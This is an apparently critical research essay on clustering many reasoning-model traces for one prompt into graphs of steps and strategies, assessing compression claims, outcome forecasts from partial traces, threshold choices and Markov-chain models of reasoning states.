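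The 33 nodes are for one trace, and the graph of all 1,000 traces will have more. Each node covers roughly ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, so the count mainly reflects how finely the researchers cut the text. A trace with 33 chunks would have about 33 nodes even if it shared nothing with any other trace. The researchers don't report the number of nodes in the whole graph, which would show much more about how far the traces overlap when compared with the total number of chunks.

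The 35-fold reduction covers the whole collection, but some of it comes from leaving information out. The method is meant to drop the different wordings of a step. The graph files probably also omit which rollout took which path. Listing 1,000 paths of 33 nodes takes 33,000 entries, and 28.78 kilobytes would allow only seven bits for each, with no room for the nodes' labels. Without that list, nobody could recover the original sequences of steps, because a merged graph also contains paths that no rollout took. An ordinary file-compression program would also shrink such repetitive text, without losing a word, but the researchers don't report how much smaller it would get.

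More fundamentally, compression is weak evidence of structure in reasoning, since any repetitive set of texts would shrink. A thousand cake recipes would shrink too, because many include a sentence about preheating the oven. In traces on one puzzle, some of the repetition has little to do with reasoning. In one graph, the researchers used separate colours for nodes that repeat part of the prompt and nodes that state the answer. Both kinds of text will recur even if the reasoning between them varies widely.

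A null comparison would help here. It repeats a measurement on data without the structure in question, to see how much of the result remains. Two such comparisons would be easy to run for semantic step clustering.

One check is to build a graph from 1,000 traces of similar length on 1,000 different puzzles. If merging shrank it nearly as much as it shrinks the graphs for single puzzles, most of the repetition would come from the model's stock phrases, and little from its reasoning about a particular puzzle.

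Another is to shuffle the chunks within each trace, which would keep the nodes the same but change the edges. The merged graph of the three invented rollouts on the base-16 problem has eight edges, counting those from the start and to the answer. Rollout 1 goes from Count (five digits at four bits each) to Zero (drop the leading zero). Swapping these two steps adds three edges, from Start to Zero, from Zero to Count and from Count to the answer, and removes none, for a total of eleven. If shuffling 1,000 real traces added many new edges, that would mean their steps tend to come in a regular order. If it added few, the arrows would contain little information beyond which steps are common.

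The researchers report neither comparison. Their main evidence that the graph captures something real is a test of whether it can predict where a half-finished trace will end. The next section examines that test.

### Reading the clusters

As a simpler check, they also read clusters to see whether each one held a single step. Most did, although they found an occasional poor one. Their published examples, from the base-16 problem, group sentences that express the same step in noticeably different words. This is encouraging, but they don't say how many clusters they read or what share were poor, and they already knew what the method was supposed to produce.

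Reading through the clusters can reveal two kinds of error. Over-merging puts different steps in one node, which can make rollouts appear to cross when they never shared a step. Over-splitting spreads one step over several nodes, so rollouts that did the same thing seem to have taken different steps. Over-merging is much easier to notice because the mismatched sentences are side by side, while spotting over-splitting requires remembering an earlier cluster that says the same thing.

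The method also seems more likely to split one step into several clusters than to merge different steps. The threshold for the embeddings is deliberately high, and GPT-4o-mini only considers pairs of clusters with an average similarity above 0.75. "Drop the leading zero" and "0110 has only three significant digits" could express the same step in the base-16 problem, but if their clusters have an average similarity of 0.6, GPT-4o-mini won't consider them and no later stage can merge them.

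Parulekar and colleagues checked their own graphs more formally. Eighteen graduate students judged whether pairs of steps made the same claim, with three people judging each pair. They agreed with the system in 83% of judgments on merged pairs, which a language model had approved, and in 98% of judgments on pairs kept apart. Each node in these graphs holds at most one step from each of 12 traces. A node made from 1,000 rollouts may hold hundreds of chunks, and nobody has published a similar check for nodes of that size.

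Even accurate clusters don't guarantee a readable graph. The semantic step clustering paper shows a graph of 100 rollouts on a puzzle about brothers and sisters, but acknowledges that the dense drawing has no obvious structure. It presents its drawings as background, not evidence.

### Would other choices give a different graph?

Anyone who builds a merged graph has to choose a unit of text, a threshold and a way of judging borderline cases. These choices could affect which steps share a node, and therefore which edges exist.

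The researchers repeated their prediction test with whole sentences instead of chunks as the unit of text. The predictions were only slightly worse, and the difference may have been chance variation between puzzles, so the elaborate chunking seems to matter little for prediction. The two graphs could still be quite different, since different graphs can predict equally well.

Xiong and colleagues instead start by splitting the text at the blank lines between paragraphs. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to number its steps and put one minimal action in each. This makes the boundaries clear, but it also changes what the model writes, and the long traces of reasoning models don't come in numbered steps.

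The choice of threshold is harder to assess because the researchers tuned both thresholds in semantic step clustering to 0.75 by hand and give no results for other values. The same value can't simply be reused in a system with a different embedding model, because embedding models give different scores to the same pair of sentences. Liang and colleagues reject cosine thresholds partly because each task may need its own embedding model and careful tuning.

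The closest measurement comes from Parulekar and colleagues, who tried thresholds from 0.45 to 0.75 in their system. Clustering separated 82.1% of all pairs of steps at 0.45 and 87.2% at 0.75, so the share that stayed together fell by more than a quarter, from 17.9% to 12.8%. They then checked the separated pairs with their language model, which would have merged between 1.5% and 2.3% of them, depending on the threshold. The loosest threshold, 0.45, missed the most merges because it produced mixed clusters that the system later had to break up.

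They chose 0.55, where the figure was 1.7%, and took this as a sign that few merges were missed. However, most pairs were separated, so 1.7% of them is 1.4% of all pairs, while at most 16.9% of all pairs stayed together. This means at least 7.7% of the pairs that the language model would have accepted never reached it.

*GraphPO* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models on merged rollouts, reports that training worked best with a moderate threshold for merging steps. A low threshold merged too much, and at a threshold of 1 the graph became a tree, in which rollouts can fork but never rejoin. The best threshold for training is not necessarily the one that groups steps most accurately.

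The third choice is how to judge borderline cases. Liang and colleagues use a small model trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike a language model whose answers are sampled at random, it always gives the same output for the same pair. They merge two steps if each entails the other, then use the complexity of the resulting graph to estimate how likely the reasoning model's answer is to be right.

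They also tried much looser rules, including one that accepts any two steps that don't contradict each other. Under that rule, "five digits at four bits each makes 20" could share a node with "66666 is 419,430 in decimal", since both are true, even though they are almost unrelated. The estimates were about as good under all the rules, but much worse without any merging. A graph can evidently be useful even if many of its nodes combine different claims, so good predictions from a merged graph don't prove that its nodes correspond to real steps.

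The strength of the model that judges which steps to merge may matter more than the rule it follows. When Parulekar and colleagues replaced their 27-billion-parameter language model with an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.3%. But the smaller model also took over extracting steps from the traces, so we can't tell whether worse merging caused the drop. Nobody seems to have reported how semantic step clustering changes when another model replaces GPT-4o-mini.

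These tests measure how useful a graph is or how many pairs a threshold separates, but not how much the finished graph changes when the settings or rollouts change. A direct test would build two graphs from the same 1,000 rollouts with different settings, then check how often two chunks that share a node in one graph also share a node in the other. The adjusted Rand index is a standard score for this agreement. It is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. Repeating the test with two separate sets of 1,000 rollouts would show whether the graph reflects the model and prompt or only the sample.

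Outsiders could run these tests now, because the researchers released code for building graphs on new prompts and a web tool for inspecting clusters and comparing the parts of a graph that correct and incorrect rollouts visit. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a study that uses the code. Liang and colleagues and Parulekar and colleagues developed their own methods and worked with about a dozen traces per question. The evidence for merging on a larger scale therefore comes from one group's work with a handful of puzzles and very short traces. Bogdan and colleagues studied traces about 13 times as long, which leave far more room for detours, rewordings and mistaken merges.

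## Does the merged graph predict where a new trace will end?

The merged graph predicts where a new trace will end to some extent. Given the start of a trace, a forecast based on the graph estimated the model's chance of reaching the right answer about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro did after reading 20 sample traces. It also beat similar forecasts made without clustering. But none of the methods was very accurate, and it isn't clear how much of the forecast's accuracy comes from the graph.

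### The test

Semantic step clustering was tested on seven prompts. One, a 2020 problem from the AIME (an American high-school mathematics competition), was used to improve the forecasting procedure, and the other six, all handwritten puzzles, were kept for the test itself. In one puzzle, everything wears shoes, including furniture. Mary has enough shoes for herself and her stool, and the question is how many more she would need to dress her chair instead. The answer is none. gpt-oss-20b wrote the traces for every prompt except a puzzle about bagels, which was too hard for it, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those.

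For each prompt, the researchers made about 100 prefixes by picking stored rollouts at random and cutting each one off at a random point, anywhere from the first chunk to the last. The model then wrote 150 new continuations of each prefix. A forecast is an estimate of the share of those continuations that end in the correct answer.

The measured share is fairly precise with 150 continuations, typically off by about four percentage points if the true share is 50%. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues), a later post by three of the same four researchers and one new co-author, recommends this kind of resampling for prediction tests in general.

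The researchers scored the forecasts by root-mean-square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - p_i)^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the measured share for prefix $i$, $\hat{p}_i$ is the forecast and $N$ is the number of prefixes. Lower is better, and the squaring makes large misses count heavily. Someone who always guesses 50% gets an RMSE of 0.5 if every prefix always leads to the same outcome, but at most 0.2 if all the shares lie between 30% and 70%.

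### How the forecast works

The procedure finds stored rollouts that resemble the prefix and looks at how they ended:

1. Cut the prefix into chunks and match each chunk to a node, which turns the prefix into a list of $L$ nodes.
2. Slide a window of $L$ nodes along each stored rollout, so that the prefix can match any part of it.
3. In each window, find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of nodes that the window and the prefix both contain in the same order. Gaps are allowed.
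4. Add up the weights of the nodes in that list. The rollout's score is the total for its best window.
5. Take the 20 rollouts with the highest scores and average their outcomes, giving higher-scoring rollouts more weight.

In symbols, the score of rollout $r$ and the forecast are

$$S(r) = \max_{w} \sum_{v \in \text{LCS}(w)} \big(1 - H(v)\big), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{r} S(r)\, c(r)}{\sum_{r} S(r)}$$

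where $w$ is a window, $\text{LCS}(w)$ is its longest common subsequence with the prefix, and $c(r)$ is 1 if the rollout ended correctly and 0 if it didn't. The sums in the forecast run over the top 20 rollouts.

The weight of a node depends on its entropy, $H(v)$, which measures how mixed the outcomes of the rollouts passing through it are. If a share $q$ of them ended correctly,

$$H(v) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

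A node with 90% correct rollouts has an entropy of 0.469 and a weight of 0.531. A node with 10% correct rollouts has the same values because it is equally informative about the answer. A node split 50/50 has an entropy of 1 and a weight of 0. The weight drops quickly between 90% and 50%, and is only 0.119 at 70%.

The base-16 example from the first section shows the effect. Take its three invented rollouts, plus the fourth one that stops at Count and wrongly answers 20. Suppose a new trace has so far gone from Count to Decimal:

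| Stored rollout | Nodes | Answer | Best match with the prefix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count, Zero | 19 | Count | 0.189 |
| 2 | Decimal, Powers, Count, Zero | 19 | Decimal | 1 |
| 3 | Count, Decimal, Powers | 19 | Count, Decimal | 1.189 |
| 4 | Count | 20 | Count | 0.189 |

Three of the four rollouts through Count ended correctly, so Count has a weight of 0.189. Both rollouts through Decimal ended correctly, so Decimal has a weight of 1. The forecast is 2.378 / 2.567, or about 93%, compared with 75% for the four rollouts overall. Rollout 4 has little influence because it shares only an uninformative node with the prefix.

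This procedure compares the prefix with individual rollouts, each rewritten as a list of nodes, and doesn't use the graph's arrows. A forecast from the graph alone would start at the prefix's last node and follow arrows in proportion to their observed frequencies until it reached an answer. The researchers don't report such a forecast, which would be a harder test because it would ignore everything before the last node. Their result is therefore evidence that the nodes are useful, but much weaker evidence about the arrows.

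They did check which parts of the procedure matter by changing one at a time and repeating the test on the six puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the average error |
|---|---|
| Average over all 1,000 rollouts instead of 20 | Slightly worse |
| Require the matching nodes to be consecutive | Slightly worse |
| Use whole sentences instead of chunks | Slightly worse |
| Compare the prefix only with the start of each rollout | Clearly worse |
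| Give every matching node the same weight | Clearly worse |
| Give the top 20 rollouts equal weight | Clearly worse |

The small differences may be chance variation between puzzles. The result for the start of each rollout is the most interesting for the graph, because it suggests that a step helps predict the answer even when it appears at different points in different traces. Merging steps by meaning, regardless of position, assumes something like this.

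### The competing forecasts

The researchers compared the graph's forecast with six others. For two, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the puzzle and the prefix, either alone or with 20 of the stored traces, and averaged five replies. Three others used embeddings without clustering. One compared the whole prefix with each whole rollout, while the other two kept the sliding window but scored it by the average cosine similarity of its sentences or chunks to those of the prefix. The sixth always guessed 50%.

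The graph had the lowest average error across the six puzzles, and Gemini with 20 traces performed similarly. Always guessing 50% beat all three embedding methods and Gemini without traces. The researchers take this as a sign that no method did very well.

They also tried giving Gemini all 1,000 traces. This cost about $280 per prompt, so they did it only for the bagel puzzle, where the error was slightly higher than with 20 traces. Gemini had searched the traces for keywords from the prefix, which is a cruder version of what the graph method does.

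Of the prompts for the two main Gemini forecasts, one includes 20 traces and identifies the correct answer, while the other has no traces and only lists the possible answers. Some of the improvement with traces may therefore come from knowing the correct answer. The prompt with traces also includes an instruction not to treat them as a statistical sample, whereas the graph method relies on counts from 1,000 rollouts.

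The researchers' main argument, that the graph matched Gemini while taking up only a thirty-fifth of the space of the original traces, is weaker than it looks. Gemini's sample of 20 traces out of 1,000 takes up about a fiftieth of the space, so it was smaller than the graph (although Gemini can also use knowledge from outside the sample). The forecast also requires every rollout's list of nodes, which the graph files probably leave out, as the previous section noted. At two bytes per node, adding those lists would cut the 35-fold reduction to roughly tenfold.

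### Nearly settled and open outcomes

Some prefixes almost always lead to the same result, right or wrong, while others lead to a mix of both. The researchers grouped prefixes by the share of their continuations that had the less common result.

When that share was below 10%, the graph did about as well as Gemini with 20 traces, and the embedding methods did very badly. Between 10% and 30%, all the methods performed similarly, though the graph did slightly worse than some. Between 30% and 50%, the graph did better than both versions of Gemini but worse than all three embedding methods.

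The embedding methods did well on the open prefixes because they forecast between 30% and 50% for the vast majority of prefixes, whatever the text contained. Such a forecast can't be far wrong when the outcome is open, but a 40% forecast is off by 60 points for a prefix that always leads to the right answer. The graph's overall lead over the embedding methods therefore comes from the nearly settled prefixes.

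A strong language model can often work out a settled outcome from the prefix alone, so the researchers hoped that statistics from many rollouts would help most when the outcome was mixed. The graph did beat Gemini in those cases, but so did methods that gave nearly the same forecast every time, which is a little disappointing.

Some of the settled prefixes may also make prediction too easy. The random cut can come as late as the last chunk, and traces often contain a provisional answer before the end. If a prefix already includes the conclusion that the bagel halves have no holes, we can predict the answer without knowing how the model reasons. The researchers don't break down the errors by prefix length, so we can't tell how well the graph predicts answers from early in a trace.

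Ivanova and colleagues control more strictly for such shortcuts. One of their tasks is to predict whether a model is about to stop thinking. Longer prefixes are more likely to be near the end, so a method could do well just by measuring length. They therefore balanced the two outcomes within each 500-token range of prefix lengths, and also within each prompt.

### Is the clustering responsible?

The embedding methods lacked entropy weights as well as clusters, so their failure alone does not establish the researchers' conclusion that clustering is crucial. The entropy weights use the known answers of the stored rollouts to decide which steps count. Without nodes there is no $H(v)$ to calculate, so the embedding methods treated every sentence alike. Removing the entropy weights from the graph clearly hurt its predictions too. A fairer comparison would give both methods information about which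 steps go with right answers, or give it to neither.

The embedding methods may also have done worse because all the traces discuss the same puzzle. Their similarity scores are probably close together, which would give the 20 chosen rollouts nearly equal weight, and equal weights also made the graph's predictions worse.

A simple alternative would be a classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same 1,000 rollouts and their answers. Ivanova and colleagues tested one alongside probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On six of their nine tasks, the best of these methods beat the best version of GPT-5.2 reading the trace. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that human reviewers often did no better than chance on its nine tasks. Matching a strong language model can therefore be a fairly weak test of a method.

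The most obvious missing comparison is even simpler. If a model solves a puzzle 80% of the time, one could forecast 80% for every prefix. For any constant forecast $c$,

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{Var}(p) + (\bar{p} - c)^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the measured shares and $\text{Var}(p)$ is their variance. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 30 points, always guessing 50% gives an RMSE of 0.42, while always guessing 80% gives 0.30. The second forecast is much better although it ignores the prefix completely. The graph method has access to this average through the stored rollouts, so it could beat the 50% guess without having learned anything from the prefix.

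The embedding methods also averaged stored rollouts, and they still did worse than always guessing 50%. But an average of only 20 rollouts is noisy. If the model solves a puzzle half the time, a forecast from 20 random rollouts will typically be off by 11 percentage points, so always guessing 50% would be more accurate on that puzzle.

Correlation would help distinguish between these explanations, since a constant forecast can't correlate with anything. The researchers mention calculating the correlation between the forecasts and the measured shares, but they report their results as RMSE.

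### The rollout that supplied the prefix

Every prefix came from one of the 1,000 rollouts used to build the graph. The researchers don't say whether they removed that rollout before making the forecast. If they didn't, the procedure compared the prefix with a stored copy of itself.

One of their sample replies suggests that the copy stayed in at least once. A Gemini model given all 1,000 bagel traces identified one that contained the exact text of the prefix. This doesn't prove that the graph forecast had the same problem, but both used the same collection.

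If the source rollout were included in the comparison, no other rollout could score higher under the formula, because the source contains every node of the prefix in the right order. Rare nodes would add to its advantage. A node that only the source rollout visits can't be matched by any other rollout, and it gets the maximum weight of 1 because it has a single outcome and therefore an entropy of 0.

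Suppose a prefix has 15 nodes. Twelve are common and have a weight of 0.1 each, and the other three, which only the source rollout visits, have a weight of 1 each. The source rollout then scores 4.2. If each of the other 19 rollouts in the top 20 matches eight of the common nodes, they score 0.8 each, and the source gets about 22% of the vote instead of the 5% it would get if all 20 counted equally.

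Including the source rollout helps on a nearly settled prefix. If 95% of continuations end correctly, the source almost certainly did too. If the other 19 rollouts gave a forecast of 60%, including the source would raise it to about 69%. On a prefix that could go either way, the source is equally likely to be right or wrong, and including it would move a perfect forecast of 50% to about 61% or 39%. Leaving the source in would make the graph look better on settled prefixes and worse on open ones, which resembles the pattern the researchers found.

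The effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. Averaging over all 1,000 rollouts would reduce the source's share of the weight to around 1% in this example, yet that change made the forecasts only slightly worse. Giving the top 20 equal weight damaged the forecasts, which could be because one rollout had an outsized influence or because several good matches deserved more weight than the rest. Anyone with the stored continuations could easily settle the question by removing each source rollout, recalculating the entropies and repeating the forecasts.

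### Six short puzzles

The roughly 600 prefixes come from only six puzzles, and prefixes from one puzzle can't show whether the method works on another. In four of the puzzles, the model must choose between two given answers. A fifth involves the remainder when a sum of cubes is divided by a number, as does the AIME problem the researchers used for tuning, so it isn't entirely new to the method.

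The test therefore supports only the conclusion that, on short puzzles a model sometimes gets wrong, a list of merged steps combined with the outcomes of earlier rollouts keeps some of the information needed to estimate how a trace will end. Each graph works only for its own prompt, so a new puzzle needs another 1,000 rollouts. Anyone who can run the model could instead continue the prefix a few dozen times and measure the share directly, so the forecast is more useful as a test of the graph than as a practical tool.

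This kind of matching may be less suited to longer problems. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each part of a trace raises the chance of a correct completion on competition mathematics. That chance often falls as the model follows a tangent, and it sometimes jumps at a single step. The graph method adds up matches across the whole prefix without giving recent steps more weight, so dozens of routine steps could outweigh one decisive step.

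Such turning points may be easier to find in a model's internal activations than in its text. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* uses activations from partway through a model's mathematical reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Its best ROC-AUC was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every trace heading for a right answer ranks above every trace heading for a wrong one. This score can't be compared directly with the graph's RMSE. Here too, the early steps of right and wrong solutions followed similar paths, and clear differences appeared only late in the reasoning.

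## Do traces on one prompt reuse a small set of strategies?

Traces on the same short mathematics problem seem to reuse a small set of strategies. A model can word a calculation in hundreds of ways, but its traces tend to use two or three methods and often switch back and forth between them. The weak point in the evidence is that a language model usually determines what counts as a strategy, and when prompted to label strategies it will probably produce some whether or not the traces contain them.

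### Naming the strategies first

A model can solve $x^2 - 5x = 6$ by factoring, completing the square or using the quadratic formula. Semantic step clustering would split each strategy into many small nodes without marking which nodes belong together. A second method, algorithmic step clustering, was designed to avoid this by making each node a whole strategy.

They first asked a language model to label the rollouts directly, but the results were brittle. Matching keywords worked better:

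1. Generate 1,000 rollouts on one prompt.
2. Give about 100 of them to a strong model, such as Gemini 3, and ask it to name the main strategies and list keywords unique to each.
3. Search the chunks of all 1,000 rollouts for the keywords. Chunks that match mark where one strategy gives way to another, and the chunks in between get the same label.
4. Require each stretch to last at least a couple of sentences, so that a passing mention doesn't count as a switch.
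5. Draw an arrow for each switch from one strategy to another, weighted by how often it occurs.

The two methods differ in the size of their units and in how much structure the researchers supply in advance. Semantic step clustering uses chunks of about ten tokens and starts with little more than a similarity threshold. Algorithmic step clustering uses units that can run to many lines and starts from a list of strategies. The researchers treat unit size and supplied structure as independent, and place their own methods at opposite extremes of both. ReasoningFlow's labels are a third combination, with small units and categories fixed in advance.

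It may be hard to find strategies without naming them first, because embeddings capture them poorly. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. Rewording two solutions with the same approach pushed them further apart than two solutions with different approaches. Correct solutions also share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated question and the answer format, and the word overlap was 61.2% on the median problem.

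But a list made in advance can be incomplete. If ten of the 1,000 rollouts use a rare strategy, there is about a 35% chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them. The strategy would then have no keywords. Unmatched chunks take a label from the matches around them, so those ten rollouts would appear to use one of the common strategies.

### Two checks with known answers

The researchers tried the method on two prompts where they knew what the graph should look like. In the "debugging" prompt, the model plays a software engineer investigating why user reports aren't being saved. The prompt offers two hypotheses, A (a front-end fault) and B (a back-end fault). Step C or D can follow A, and step E or F can follow B. The model has to choose one hypothesis and follow it through.

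The graph was the expected tree, forking near the start, with no arrows between follow-up steps on opposite branches. It also had arrows from the follow-up steps back to the hypotheses, which the researchers attribute to the model reconsidering before it answers. A rollout could therefore visit C, return to a hypothesis, and later visit E without creating an arrow between C and E, so the tree doesn't show that every rollout kept to one branch.

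The prompt specifies this tree and contains distinctive phrases for the keyword search, such as "network console" and "server logs". A tangled graph would have meant that the method was broken. Recovering the tree shows that the labelling works in an easy case, but it doesn't show whether traces are orderly when the prompt leaves the order open.

In the second prompt, "minimum-square", the model must find the minimum of $x^2 + y^2$ when $x + y = 10$. It can use calculus, complete the square, or apply the AM–GM inequality (the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product). All three give $x = y = 5$ and a minimum of 50. In the graph, several starting strategies led to one shared node for the idea that $x = y$.

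This is a slightly better test because the prompt doesn't name the methods. Still, the minimum occurs only at $x = y$, so every successful method has to reach that point. This requirement doesn't explain the heavy return arrow between the shared node and AM–GM. The researchers take the arrow as a sign that gpt-oss-20b prefers to verify its answer with that inequality. They may be right, but the arrow only shows the order of the two steps, and someone would have to read the passages to confirm that they are checks.

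### Switching between strategies

On the base-16 problem, the researchers found the two strategies described in the first section, converting 66666 to decimal and counting four bits per digit. They numbered these strategies 0 and 1. One rollout followed the sequence 1 → 0 → 1 → 0 → 1, and others followed 0 → 1 → 0 or 1 → 0 → 1 → 0 → 1 → 0 → 1. Many rollouts switched repeatedly, but the researchers don't report how many.

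Any sequence of switches between two labels has to alternate, so the alternation here isn't a finding. The number of switches is more interesting, because six is a lot for a problem that takes about three lines to solve. The graph doesn't show how many times each rollout switched. It has the same two nodes and two arrows whether the rollouts switch twice or six times, and its weights give only the total number of switches across rollouts.

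The researchers think that models often return to a strategy to check their work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives this some support. It separates "rechecks", which verify an earlier result, from "rethinks", which revise the approach, and reports that rechecks dominate on easier problems. However, the arrows don't reliably show this distinction. A model that repeats the calculation 5 × 4 is checking its work without switching strategy, so no arrow appears. If it converts to decimal to confirm the 19, the resulting arrow looks the same as one from a model that has given up on counting digits.

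The researchers also compared two models on the "cubes" problem, which gives $a + b = 7$ and $ab = 10$ and asks for $a^3 + b^3$. Many gpt-oss-20b rollouts reached the final arithmetic and then returned to an earlier strategy to check it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 commonly switched between two strategies and never treated the two unknowns as roots of a quadratic equation. So the graph seems to depend on the model as well as the problem. But this comparison covers only one problem, and the graph can miss a strategy if a model describes it in words that aren't on the keyword list.

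*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* gives broader evidence that the number of strategies is small. It used 469 competition mathematics problems, each with at least three confirmed ways to reach the answer. GPT-5.2 sorted each model's correct solutions by strategy. Sixteen correct solutions covered an average of 2.3 strategies for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. After standard reinforcement learning, both averages were about 1.8, and some variants designed to preserve diversity lowered them to about 1.5. These are small models, and the count leaves out failed attempts, which may be more varied.

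### Types of step and the odds of moving between them

A strategy graph with weighted arrows is close to a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves among a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. Several groups have fitted Markov chains to reasoning traces, using types of step as the states, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. These groups combine traces from many prompts, so their results describe patterns in a model's reasoning across problems more than the strategies it uses on a single prompt.

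Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used five states, three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and six datasets covering mathematics, factual questions and common sense. They clustered steps by the model's internal activations, then estimated the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{k} C_{ik}}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the number of times that $j$ came directly after $i$. To test the chain, they generated artificial sequences of states from these probabilities and compared the average position of each state with its position in real traces. They report nine combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, the five states came in exactly the same order in the artificial and real traces.

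The way the steps are represented may explain most of this result. Each step is represented by 64 numbers calculated from a running total of the activations so far. Adding another step can never make any of these numbers smaller, so they grow as the trace goes on. Clustering steps by these numbers will tend to separate early steps from late ones whatever the steps are about, and a chain built on such clusters would get the order right almost automatically.

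The names of the states add to this suspicion. Yu and colleagues named each cluster by hand after reading its steps. For one model on a dataset of social situations, on average "Answer Synthesis" came third of the five states and "Scenario Description" came fourth. If the names were accurate, the scenario description should come before the answer is put together.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, used the same running total with seven states, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and six benchmarks. They also measured what they call reasoning energy, which is how much the relationships among a step's tokens change from one layer to the next, summed over all layers. Energy varied with the type of step, in ways that differed between models. The final state had the highest energy in examples from Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the lowest in Phi-4-mini. Wrong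 traces tended to have lower energy in some states, especially near the end.

Wei and colleagues then used the energy and the sequence of states, together with the token count, to detect wrong answers. Their detector beat one that used the token count alone in 12 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in three and lost in three. Only two of the gains in F1 were larger than 0.02. Some of the high scores are also weak evidence that the detector works. Phi-4-mini answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly on the MuSiQue benchmark, so flagging every trace as wrong would give an F1 of 0.974, the same score that Wei and colleagues report.

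Both studies either had the models number their steps or relied on explicit step markers, so it isn't clear that the same states would appear in the long, unnumbered traces of reasoning models.

### What repeated checking does to a Markov chain

Both studies use a first-order Markov chain, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current one:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

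Checking is a problem for this assumption, because whether a model needs to check its work depends on whether it has already done so. Suppose every rollout on the base-16 problem counts the digits, converts to decimal as a check, returns to the count and answers. Each rollout leaves the counting node twice, once for the conversion and once for the answer, so the chain gives each exit a probability of 50%. The chain therefore predicts that half the rollouts answer without checking, a quarter check once and a quarter check at least twice. The predicted average of one check per rollout is right, but three quarters of the predicted rollouts follow paths that no real rollout took.

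*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) measured this effect in real traces from four reasoning models on four benchmarks. A language model sorted the steps into setup, computation, checking and final answer. Overall, a computation step was followed by checking 14.7% of the time. The rate was 27.1% when the step before the computation was a check, and 12.6% when it was more computation. A first-order chain can't represent this difference. A second-order chain, which uses the last two states, scored best on BIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters.

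Their data also suggest that frequent checking doesn't by itself indicate a correct trace. Wrong traces moved from computation to checking more often than correct ones (17.2% vs. 13.2%) and from checking back to computation less often (28.3% vs. 34.2%).

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, reached a different conclusion about memory. They inferred states from the internal activations of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the models effectively used 2.6 to 5.8 states on average. For reasoning models, a first-order chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, had the best BIC in the large majority of runs.

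The two results are compatible because they use different kinds of states. In the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied, about 80% of sentences had the same state as the sentence before, so their states are more like long phases than single actions. Their fitting procedure also assumes a first-order chain when it assigns sentences to states, which probably makes the resulting sequence look more first-order. For a graph meant to show checking, the result from Chang and colleagues is more relevant. However, adding memory means estimating many more probabilities. With four states, a first-order chain has 12 free probabilities, a second-order chain has 48 and a third-order chain has 192.

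### Would a labeller find strategies in anything?

K-means, the clustering procedure that Yu and colleagues used, returns five clusters when it is set to find five. Similarly, a language model asked for the key strategies in 100 rollouts will probably list some even if the rollouts share few. For example, in *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed 4,057 contrasts between reasoning styles, which clustering reduced to six, such as top-down against bottom-up. A language model then assigned every response to one side of each contrast, whether or not either side fitted well.

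People rated the output of this process as reasonable 92–97% of the time, compared with 51% for labels that earlier researchers had chosen in advance. But the four annotators divided up the 100 responses, so only one person rated each. They also judged labels they were shown, which are easy to accept if they sound sensible. Nobody tested whether two people would independently choose the same labels.

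A better check is to show people two solutions and ask whether they use the same strategy. For *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), two mathematical annotators did this for 600 pairs without knowing which training method had produced them. They agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and on separate pairs the automatic labels had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. This is good evidence that judgments of "same strategy" don't just reflect one labeller's taste.

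GPT-5.2 matched human labels less often on borderline cases. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, two annotators judged each of 80 pairs of solutions. They agreed on 64, and the authors settled the other 16. GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only two of the 64 clear pairs, which means it disagreed on ten of the 16 disputed ones. But repeating the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge didn't change the paper's conclusions.

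The labeller's instructions also affect the grouping. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), the labeller is allowed to put every solution in its own group, so it can report that no strategies are shared. But it must also ignore any difference that isn't "strictly high-level", which tends to reduce the number of groups. *FlowBalance* (2026) tells its labeller not to infer a method that the text doesn't contain, and removes identifying information from the summaries before grouping them.

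The researchers report none of these controls for algorithmic step clustering. I still trust the two strategies on the base-16 problem, because they clearly use different mathematics. The number of strategies on a less familiar problem, and the arrows between them, need more evidence. One could give two labellers separate samples of 100 rollouts and compare how their keywords label the remaining 800. One could also give a labeller 100 rollouts that all use the same method and check whether it still finds several.

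The number of switches should also be compared with what a random order would produce. Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences in their traces, and the long phases largely broke up, as expected if the phases depend on the order of the reasoning. The same test would be easy to run on keywords. If ten chunks of a rollout contain a keyword, five for each strategy, a random order would produce five switches on average before the minimum-length rule removed any. The rollout that became 1 → 0 → 1 → 0 → 1 has four switches.

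## Do correct traces follow one route or several?
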